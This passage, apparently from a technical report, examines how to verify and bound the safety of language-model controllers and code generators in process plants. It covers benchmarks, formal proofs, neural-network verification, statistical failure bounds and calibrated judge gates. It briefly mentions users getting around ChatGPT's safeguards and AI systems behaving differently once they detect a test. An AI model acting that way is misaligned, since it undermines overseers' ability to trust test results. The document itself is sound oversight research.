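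They also clarified requirements that had left too much open. Any score computed with the original checks partly reflects the quality of those checks. The 37% figure comes from a single research benchmark, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in a working plant's specification. But specialists wrote this benchmark specifically for verification, so plant engineers should not assume that their own properties are correct.

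Software can find some of these defects without a program to test. A solver can look for a combination of readings that leaves no permitted output, and finding one reveals a contradiction. It can also look for behaviour that violates a property, and if there is none, the property is a tautology.

Missing properties are harder to find. One way to look for them is to damage a correct program on purpose and verify it again. If an engineer deletes "AND level_ok" from the tank's interlock and every property still holds, the specification does not protect the heating element. This technique finds gaps only around functions that the program already has. It would not reveal that a limit on heater cycles is missing, because the program has no such limit to delete.

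Process plants have an older method for this problem, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level and temperature. For the tank, "more level" raises the possibility of hot water overflowing, which neither requirement covers. A language model could reasonably help, since the team would lose only the time spent reading a poor suggestion. The method still depends on which hazards the team can imagine.

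### Programs tested against a simulated plant

*PLCWorld*, released in October 2026, evaluates a program by what happens to the equipment instead of by the program's properties. In every scan, a simulated plant responds to the program's outputs and produces the program's next inputs. Half of the 100 tasks involve moving equipment, and half involve handling workpieces. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, for a total of 473 cases. A case succeeds if the plant reaches its goal in time and by a permitted sequence of events. The benchmark counts safety violations separately.

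Checking only the order of a program's outputs can miss faults that depend on how the plant behaves. For example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands are in the right order.

To check the requirements during the benchmark's development, four experienced engineers reviewed the tasks, which led to revisions of 18. In one, it was unclear whether a rule against starting early applied to switching on a motor already at its target position. Correct reference programs then passed all 473 cases, and 72 alternative programs passed the cases they covered. Each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule meant to catch it.

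GPT-5.5, writing programs without tools or feedback, succeeded in 84% of easy cases, 84% of medium ones and 25% of hard ones. Easy tasks involve a single function, medium tasks coordinate several functions of one job, and hard tasks coordinate separate jobs that share equipment. The hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs, so shared equipment may not be the only reason they are harder. Doubling the time limit raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that few of the failing programs were merely slow. Success did not guarantee safety, since 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758 successful cases included a safety violation.

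#### No consistent gain from generating and checking

The researchers also adapted four systems that generate and check code, and ran them all with GPT-5.5:

| System | Successful cases, of 473 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% |

The choice of tasks could explain the difference between each of the four and this run of GPT-5.5. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse than the average of three such runs. The adaptations had limited budgets and left out parts of the original systems, so these results do not establish how well the originals perform.

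*PLCWorld* also reports an "execution gap", the share of cases that ended in failure or a safety violation among programs that had passed a common entry check. For GPT-5.5 alone, it was 37%. The entry check only parses the program and confirms that it has the required structure, declares its inputs and outputs correctly and never writes to an input. It uses neither a compiler nor a model checker, so the execution gap is not the failure rate of formally verified programs.

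Formal verification took place only inside LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, and it rarely finished. In LLM4PLC, the model checker accepted one of 100 plans. In Agents4PLC, it had two minutes for each attempt, with these results:

| Last recorded check in Agents4PLC | Programs | Successful cases | Cases with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 |
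| Properties satisfied only vacuously | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 |
| Out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 |

The verified programs and the programs that violated a property both succeeded in about 92% of cases. This suggests that some of the generated properties were stricter than the task required, or failed only for inputs that the simulated plant never produces. It doesn't show that verification was useless, because the groups are small and contain different tasks.

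#### One misreading in the code and the properties

All three failures among the verified programs came from one program, which was supposed to release a workpiece onto a receiver. An input called X22 confirms that the workpiece has arrived, but GPT-5.5 treated it as a signal that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for X22 before opening the gripper. Two of the generated properties contained the same mistake, and one of them required X22 to be true whenever the program commanded the gripper to open. The program satisfied both properties. In the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions.

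Agents4PLC generated the properties without access to the code, but the two were still not independent, because the same language model produced both from the same description. Schweidtmann and Demeyer warn about this lack of independence when one model reviews another's design.

The model checker missed the problem because it had no plant model and let X22 take any value in any scan. Free inputs are sound for proving a prohibition, because a program that never does something in any run, including the impossible ones, never does it in the real plant. But they can't show that a task is able to finish, because the only runs that finish may be impossible ones. Here, the task finished only in runs where the receiver signaled a workpiece that was still in the gripper. A one-line plant model, "X22 stays false until the gripper has opened", would have exposed the mistake.

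*PLCWorld* also depends on a plant model. It does not compare the simulated responses with measurements from real equipment, and its simulator leaves out contact forces and deformation.

### Keeping the plant model accurate

A plant model that starts out correct can be wrong a year later. The tank's ModelPlex monitor raises an alarm if the temperature reading rises by more than 4 °C in a minute. It would miss the limescale, because the stored heat still warms the water by no more than 2 °C a minute, but for longer.

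The engineers therefore also need to check the total rise in the reading after each cut-off. According to the plant model, the reading can rise by at most 6 °C after the gate sends "off": 1 °C while the heater is switching off, 3 °C from stored heat, and 2 °C if the sensor's error swings from one extreme to the other. If it rises further, at least one assumption is false.

In normal use, this alarm could come too late. If the sensor's error stays constant, the stored heat can grow to between 5 and 6 °C before the alarm sounds, and the water could by then reach 92 or 93 °C. Running the check regularly at a low temperature, say 50 °C, is better because a few extra degrees do no damage there. The threshold must also leave room for growth between checks. If the engineers are confident that the stored heat will stay below 5 °C until the next check, a cut-off at 81 °C keeps the proof valid.

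Plant documents also become outdated. Schweidtmann and Demeyer write that when someone replaces a pump, engineers have to update the piping diagram, hydraulic calculation, layout, instrument list and control logic by hand. In older plants, engineers often have to reconstruct the current state from scanned drawings and outdated records before they can assess any change. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose keeping the whole design in linked, version-controlled files, where each item points to its source.

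Proofs would fit naturally into such a system. If the tank's 30% figure were linked to the drawing of the heating element, correcting the drawing would immediately mark the proof as out of date. However, the proposal is mostly untried in plants, and an error in a shared file spreads to everything that relies on it.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of proof could also make powerful AI systems safe in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that it could, and that nothing weaker will do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

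1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants, so they should have to meet standards at least as strict.
2. Testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.
3. Failure rates from tests apply only while the conditions of use resemble the tests. That can change as the world changes, when people attack the system, or if the system behaves differently once it detects a test.
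4. Harm is an effect on the world. Ruling it out therefore takes a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
5. With a world model and a formal specification of acceptable effects, a verifier can produce a proof that others can check, or at least an upper limit on the probability of harm.

They conclude that high assurance needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

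Because the exact world model may not be known, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of models in their definition, and they say the model should err on the side of including too many possible effects. For the tank, the engineers could prove that the 90 °C limit holds for every amount of stored heat from 3 to 8 °C. The resulting threshold of 78 °C would remain valid as the limescale builds up, but the water would be cooler from the start.

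### The objections, and how they apply to a plant

Critics mostly attack the fourth and fifth steps. They argue that a proof is about symbols and any world model is an approximation, so the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. They also doubt that anyone can model the threats that matter most, because those act through human bodies and minds. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

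Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state that nobody can collect, such as the condition of every cell in a body. AI may become good at proofs well before it becomes good at building world models. If only a superhuman AI can build such models, they will arrive too late to make that AI safe. A proof about a design also does not show that the actual machine matches the design. Defenders of formal verification reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones.

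The objection about complexity is much weaker for a single plant, because engineers built the plant from known parts and can describe most harms as limits on temperature, pressure and level. The tank's model needs six bounds and no description of a human body. The objection is stronger if a toxic release could reach the neighbours, or if the chemistry is poorly understood. A model can also be too large for the calculation, as it is for the acetone plant, which has 113 variables.

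The objection about starting data is also weaker, because a proof by invariant only needs the plant to start somewhere inside a safe region. Instruments can often confirm that it does, but not always. The tank, for example, has no sensor that measures limescale.

Plant owners are also in a good position to check that the machine matches what the proof assumes. They can compare the controller's program with the verified version, measure how fast the drain runs and look inside the cabinets. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't do any of this. Owners must repeat these checks as parts wear out and technicians replace them. They don't need a superhuman AI to write the plant model, because chemical engineers have written mass and energy balances for generations.

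The objection that proofs are about symbols applies to plants too. A measurement can refute a bound but never prove it. If the water warms by less than 3 °C after each of a hundred cut-offs, it could still warm by 4 °C after the next one. Every proof about a plant therefore depends on numbers that come from measurement and judgement. Such a proof is still useful because it greatly reduces what people need to check. For the tank, they have to check six bounds and a short list of assumptions instead of every command that a language model might propose. The proof does not cover harms that nobody has listed.

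### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea on real systems through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, but it has since moved away from physical plants.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, and committed £22 million to eight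 cybersecurity projects. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, lists industrial process control only among possible applications. Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple as director, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA attributes the change of direction to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not report that modelling physical systems had failed, so the decision is little evidence either way about modelling plants. But it means a well-funded test of the idea on physical equipment will not happen as planned.

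Some of the remaining work could still be useful to plants. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann expects that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit specifications, and software that compares incoming observations with the mathematical model while a system is running.

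## Proving properties of the language model itself

The proofs about gates and safe regions show nothing about the quality of the language model's proposals. How much engineers can prove about the model's output depends on what they claim. Suppose the language-model operator reads the tank's alarms and replies with a command. The weakest claim is that the reply always has a permitted form. A stronger claim is that the reply stays the same when the readings change slightly, and the strongest is that the reply is the right one.

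### A reply in a permitted form

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score s gets the probability eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

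*Constrained decoding* removes the forbidden tokens before each pick. Engineers first write a grammar, which defines every permitted output. For the tank, the grammar could allow "heater on", "heater off" and "drain for d minutes", with d from 1 to 7. If each word or number is one token, the procedure is:

1. Fixed code lists the tokens that can still lead to a complete command. At the start, these are "heater" and "drain".
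2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
3. The software picks one of the remaining tokens. After "heater", only "on" and "off" remain.
4. The code allows the marker that ends the output only when the command is complete.

The proof uses an invariant: the text so far can still become a permitted command. This is true of the empty text, and every pick preserves it. Since the output can end only when the command is complete, every finished output is a permitted command. ∎

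*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this for grammars in general. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, the numbers set in training, but on the code that applies the grammar. The guarantee applies only to finished output, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that it covers neither termination nor meaning. A grammar that permits text of any length may let the model write forever, but every tank command ends after at most four tokens.

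Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to constraining a model's output with a grammar. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does most of the computation in advance, and reports that models then write almost as fast as they do without a grammar.

Removing tokens can also distort the model's choice. Suppose 60% of its unconstrained replies start with "heater" and 40% with "drain". After "heater", it usually warns that the sensor looks faulty and completes a valid command only 5% of the time. After "drain", it completes one 90% of the time. Valid heater commands then make up 3% of all replies and valid drain commands 36%, so only one valid command in 13 is for the heater. With constrained decoding, 60% of the commands are for the heater, because the model picks the first word without accounting for what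 the grammar will remove later. *GrammarRL* (2026) addresses this by training the model with the grammar in force and rewarding whole outputs. A simpler precaution is to include "call the operator" among the permitted replies, so that the grammar never forces the model to replace a warning with a command.

A well-formed command can still be dangerous. For example, the grammar allows "heater on" whether the tank is full or nearly empty. The fixed code could read the level and remove "on" from the grammar below 37.5%, but the level could change before the command reaches the controller. The plant would therefore still need a gate outside the model.

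### The same reply for slightly different inputs

A network f that sorts inputs into classes is *locally robust* at an input x₀, with radius ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each of its numbers.

If a network is robust to input changes of up to ε, a sensor error no larger than ε can't change its answer. The answer can still be wrong, since a network that never raises an alarm is robust for every input.

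Take a tiny network that reads only the tank's temperature. Its input x is the reading minus 70 °C, and it has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, 2x − 1), y = a − b.

The network raises an alarm if y exceeds 0.6. At x = 0, y is 0, so there is no alarm. The sensor may be wrong by up to 1 °C, so the engineers want to prove that no x from −1 to 1 triggers an alarm.

**Interval bounds** follow the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Here a lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, b also lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which is above 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. This bound is too high because it combines a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls such errors "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations".

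**Linear relaxation** keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and b is never below the line c(2x − 1) for any slope c from 0 to 1. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − c(2x − 1).

With c = 0.25, the terms in x cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.75. No other slope gives a tighter bound, so the result is still inconclusive.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem where a neuron switches on. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is exactly x and b is at least 0.5(2x − 1), so y is at most 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, and the network never raises the alarm. ∎

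### How large a network the tools can handle

A neuron called a ReLU is either on or off, so verifying a network with n of them can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every such network would therefore also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

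Verification doesn't always require checking the worst-case number of cases. Katz and colleagues verified properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-warning system for aircraft. One property was that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which could mean about 10⁹⁰ cases, but the verification program could ignore many of the neurons.

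Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the tools have come. Each question asks whether a given network has a given property, and a tool settles it with a proof or a counterexample. The table shows results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
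|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters, the values set during training, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, so the proof leaves out most of the network's behaviour. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because the benchmark's designers left out the easy questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had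 also removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples, so this benchmark can't show whether a tool reports proofs of false claims.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and had no such answers. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Memory limits the size of network that standard tools can check, because all their working data has to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread the data over several processors.

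### What attention adds

Language models are usually transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

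Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, their product qk is never above q − k + 1, a linear bound that is simple to pass on to the next layer. But at q = 1 and k = −1 this bound is 3, while the product is −1. A second bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at q = −1 and k = 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a method that searches for the best mixture of the two bounds for each product. On transformers with six layers, it could certify changes to a word up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The paper still describes transformer verification as being "at a very early stage".

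Softmax makes a token's attention weights sum to 1, but a tool that bounds each weight separately loses this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so it would be unclear which token gets the most attention. Since the lower limits already sum to 1, however, the only possible values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

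These difficulties grow with the length of the input. The model scores pairs of tokens many times in every layer, and eight tokens have 64 pairs, while a 4,000-token alarm log has 16 million. Each token the model generates also becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about the first token of a reply does not extend to the rest.

Some language models avoid attention and carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, but it is also hard to prove bounds for them over long text. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), one method's bounds for such models remained useful over only 1 to 16 tokens with a small computing budget, and over at least 1,024 tokens with a budget 64 times as large. No tested method gave a bound that holds for text of arbitrary length.

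### The largest transformers so far

Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would keep the same most likely next token under small changes to the numbers that represent its input. They succeeded for 20 of 50 inputs, each eight tokens long. The result is not strictly a proof, because they estimated part of the bound from samples and doubled that estimate as a safety factor.

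The changes were also tiny, at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token replaced. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original. In a plant, such a certificate would not cover an alarm log if even one word changed.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained complete proofs at the same scale by simplifying the model's arithmetic and replacing some of its attention with short programs. Somani proved that, on 1,280 specified prompts, one pathway through the modified model chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof does not apply to the unmodified model.

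These results may not be the limit, since Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 method aimed at large GPT models. But Llama 3.2, the smallest language model in the OperAItor experiments, has 3 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as GPT-2, and its prompts were much longer than eight tokens.

### The argument that correctness is out of reach

The case against proving that a language model's answers are right has three premises:

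1. Correctness over free text has no formal definition.
2. The possible inputs are far too numerous to check one by one.
3. Bounds that cover many inputs at once loosen with every layer, until they no longer prove anything.

Correctness can't be proved for a model of any size unless it is defined. Once it is defined, either checking every input or computing tight bounds would be enough for a proof, so the argument needs both of its other premises to rule one out.

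Engineers can precisely define correct answers for many narrow tasks, though not for a task like "summarise what matters in this log". Suppose the model reads 20 alarms, each on or off, and answers "normal", "call the operator" or "shut down". Engineers can write down which answers are acceptable for each combination of alarms. They can also require only a weaker property, for example that the model never answers "normal" when the low-level alarm is on.

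Some researchers keep free text as the input and verify only a small part of the system. One benchmark in the competition report uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The best tools settled all 1,080 regions of possible lists, proving that the classification stays the same throughout 418 of them and finding counterexamples in the other 662. However, no proof shows that a reworded sentence falls inside a proved region, because that depends on the unverified language model.

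There are too many possible texts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. Reasoning about all texts at once also has limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every idealised transformer whether some input produces a given kind of output. If the transformer uses numbers of fixed size, as on real computers, an algorithm can decide this, but it can still take exponential time or worse. Neither result rules out a proof about a particular model with a short, fixed-format input.

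There is good evidence that the premise about depth is true of today's methods. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the token that gets the most attention stays the same under small changes. In GPT-2's first layer, they certified this in 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which a search for counterexamples found none. In the second of its twelve layers, they certified it in 47.9% of cases, while the search found no counterexample in 78.1%. The problem is largely absent in small networks with few inputs, as the ACAS Xu results show. An exhaustive check avoids it altogether because it computes no bounds.

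### Running every input

Twenty alarm bits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the model takes 0.1 second for each, one machine can test them all in about 29 hours. If every answer is acceptable, this proves the property for all combinations without any analysis of the model's weights. The simulated acetone plant in OperAItor has 22 alarms, which would take just under five days. Every further bit doubles the time, so 30 bits would take 3.4 years on one machine, or 12 days on a hundred, and 40 bits would take about 3,500 years on one.

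Measurements can be included if they are coarse enough. The tank's level and temperature, each recorded from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, have about a million combinations, which would take 28 hours to check.

The proof rests on three assumptions about how the model runs in the plant.

The result holds only if the model's weights stay fixed. It becomes invalid if the supplier updates the model or someone compresses it to run faster. Engineers therefore need their own copy, with a digital fingerprint to show that the weights have not changed.

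Inference must be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same answer. This requires the software to pick the highest-scoring token instead of choosing at random. Even then, rounded sums depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware or with the other requests a server is processing, so two nearly equal scores may swap order. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions for checking counterexamples for a similar reason. Engineers can do the same, and can treat every input with nearly tied scores as a failure.

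*There is no other input.* The instructions to the model must stay the same, and it must have no memory of earlier requests, no retrieved documents and no notes from technicians. Adding even the hour and minute to the prompt creates 1,440 versions of each alarm combination, which would extend the 29-hour run to nearly five years.

The run produces a table of about a million answers, which fits in roughly a megabyte. The plant can easily remove all three assumptions by storing this table and looking up each answer instead of running the language model. The model is then needed only before the plant starts, as with a model that writes controller code, and the trusted base shrinks to the table, the check and the lookup program.

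### Replacing the language model

If engineers can define the right answer for every combination of alarms, they can often write the rules directly. For example, the single rule "If the low-level alarm is on, never answer 'normal'" covers half of the million rows. A solver can also check such rules for 40 alarms without listing the combinations. The figure of 3,500 years applies only to a program that engineers have to test by giving it inputs and checking its outputs.

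A small network makes more sense when the answer has to come from data, such as estimating a pump's remaining life from its vibration. The competition includes networks that do a similar job for aircraft parts. Their verified properties include that the estimate stays within a given range for given inputs, and that it moves in the expected direction as a reading worsens. A network can satisfy all its verified properties and still give poor estimates. Another benchmark, cersyve, tests whether a network describes an invariant safe region. The best tools settled all 12 of its cases, for systems with two to six state variables.

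Narrow tasks may be done almost as well without a language model, as Kim's comparison with a conventional classifier suggests. But a language model is still useful for input with no fixed format. Suppose it reads the technicians' notes and sets one of the 20 bits, "level sensor under repair". No proof covers whether it sets the bit correctly, but the engineers can find out how much a mistake would matter by comparing the table's answers for all 524,288 pairs of rows that differ only in that bit. If setting the bit wrongly could turn "shut down" into "normal", a person should confirm the bit's value first.

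## Statistical evidence and the reliability that safety functions need

Engineers cannot prove that a language model will set the bit "level sensor under repair" correctly from a technician's note, but they can test it on a few hundred notes for which they know the right answer. From the number of mistakes, they can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, with a stated confidence. This limit applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the tested ones, whereas a proof rules out failure in every case that the plant model allows.

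### What a run of successes shows

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, engineers can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record too unlikely, and the usual limit is 5%. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

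For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. ∎

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the exact figures as 299 trials for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a 1% bound would then require about 470 trials.

The 95% confidence level describes the test method. A model that misreads one note in 50 would complete 299 trials without an error about 0.24% of the time. A model that misreads one note in 200 would do so 22% of the time, so completing every trial correctly does not show that a model makes no errors.

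This evidence falls far short of a proof because random tests can miss rare faults. For example, the faulty drain gate with the wrapped subtraction allows a 14-minute drain at a level of 65%. If the language-model operator proposes such a drain once in 10,000 commands, 299 random commands have a 3% chance of exposing the fault, while an attempt to prove the code correct exposes it at once.

### The reliability bands

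IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines the four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A function that acts at most once a year has a limit on its failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. A function that acts more often, or all the time, has a limit on its failures per hour. The table adds the failure-free record that would show, with 95% confidence, that a function is at least inside each band:

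| Level | Failures per demand | Demands without failure | Failures per hour | Time without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC (1998) sets as the lower limits for a single system.

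The times follow from the same argument. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand plants could provide those hours in 3.4 years, but their hours can be added together this way only if the plants are identical.

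The figures for demands are much quicker to test, since a language model can answer 3,000 questions in an afternoon. However, dangerous situations are rare in a well-run plant, so engineers have to invent or simulate most of the questions, and the resulting bound applies only to questions of that kind. Small test sets also give weak bounds, even when no failures occur. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 39 runs without a trip, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the probability of a trip per run, and only for disturbances chosen in the same way.

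Safety engineers calculate a relay's rate of random hardware failures from the records of standard parts, so they don't have to observe the relay for 3,400 years. Design mistakes are different because they cause a failure every time the same conditions arise. To address them, the draft of Part 3 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment requires developers to use particular techniques, graded by how dependable the software has to be. A proof fits this approach well because it rules out design mistakes relative to the specification, while the parts data cover the relay. A language model fits it badly because it has no standard parts with known failure rates, and nobody has a development technique that keeps design mistakes out.

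### When old trials stop counting

The rule of 3/n assumes independent trials. Suppose the 300 notes are 30 notes, each reworded ten times, and the model gets all ten versions of a note right or all ten wrong. The engineers then have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The steps of a single run are not independent trials either. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that each step of a language-model agent builds on the text before it, so an early misreading can cause errors in all the later steps. Counting each whole run as one trial avoids this problem, but a plant collects far fewer runs than steps.

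A bound on the failure rate may no longer hold when plant conditions change. Suppose the model misreads every note about frozen pipes and no others, and such notes make up 0.5% of the test set. Its failure rate is 0.5%, within the 1% bound. In a cold January, when one note in five mentions frozen pipes, the rate rises to 20%. Separate test sets for summer and winter would help, but each would need its own 299 trials.

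When a new version of the model is installed, the record from earlier versions no longer counts. Tan limits a statistical guarantee to one population of cases and one version, and requires recalibration after a material change in either. Bensalem and colleagues also require fresh estimates after every update. If a supplier replaces the model every six months, one plant collects about 4,400 hours per version. Even without a failure, the plant can show only that the failure rate is below 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a bound about 70 times too high for SIL 1. A hundred plants running the same version without a failure would together collect just enough hours to support SIL 1 before the next update.

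Adding a second model as a cross-check helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. If each model misses 1% of dangerous commands, two models with independent errors would both miss only 1 in 10,000, but two that make the same mistakes would still miss 1 in 100. Tan cites 2025 research by a different Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

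### Conformal calibration

Some gates have to rely on a fallible judge, because no exact check exists for what they need to know. Suppose a second language model scores each proposed command from 0 to 1 for how strongly it seems to contradict the technicians' notes. The gate blocks every command that scores at or above a threshold. *Conformal calibration* chooses the threshold so that the gate misses at most a chosen share α of the real contradictions:

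1. Experts collect n commands that really do contradict the notes, and the judge scores each one.
2. The engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. They set the threshold at the k-th lowest score.

The proof needs only one assumption, that the next contradiction comes from the same source as the n examples, so that its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest k places. The chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α. ∎

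The argument holds even if the judge is poor. With 19 examples and α = 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score among the known contradictions. With 18 examples, k is 0, so no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block everything.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, which makes it weaker than a 95% upper bound. With 19 examples, about one calibration in seven produces a threshold that misses more than 10% of contradictions. To keep the risk of any miss below 5% over a run of 100 commands, engineers can allow a 0.05% risk per command, which requires at least 1,999 labelled contradictions. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs removes this factor of 100, though engineers then need comparable runs instead of comparable commands.

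### What a fallible judge costs

Ray's theorem about enforceable rules assumes that every answer the gate relies on is correct. His second result covers judges that make mistakes. Lowering the threshold for blocking a command catches more violations but also blocks more harmless commands, and Ray finds the exact limit of this tradeoff for a single decision. The best rule divides the probability of the judge's evidence if the command is harmless by its probability if the command is a violation, and allows the commands with the highest ratios.

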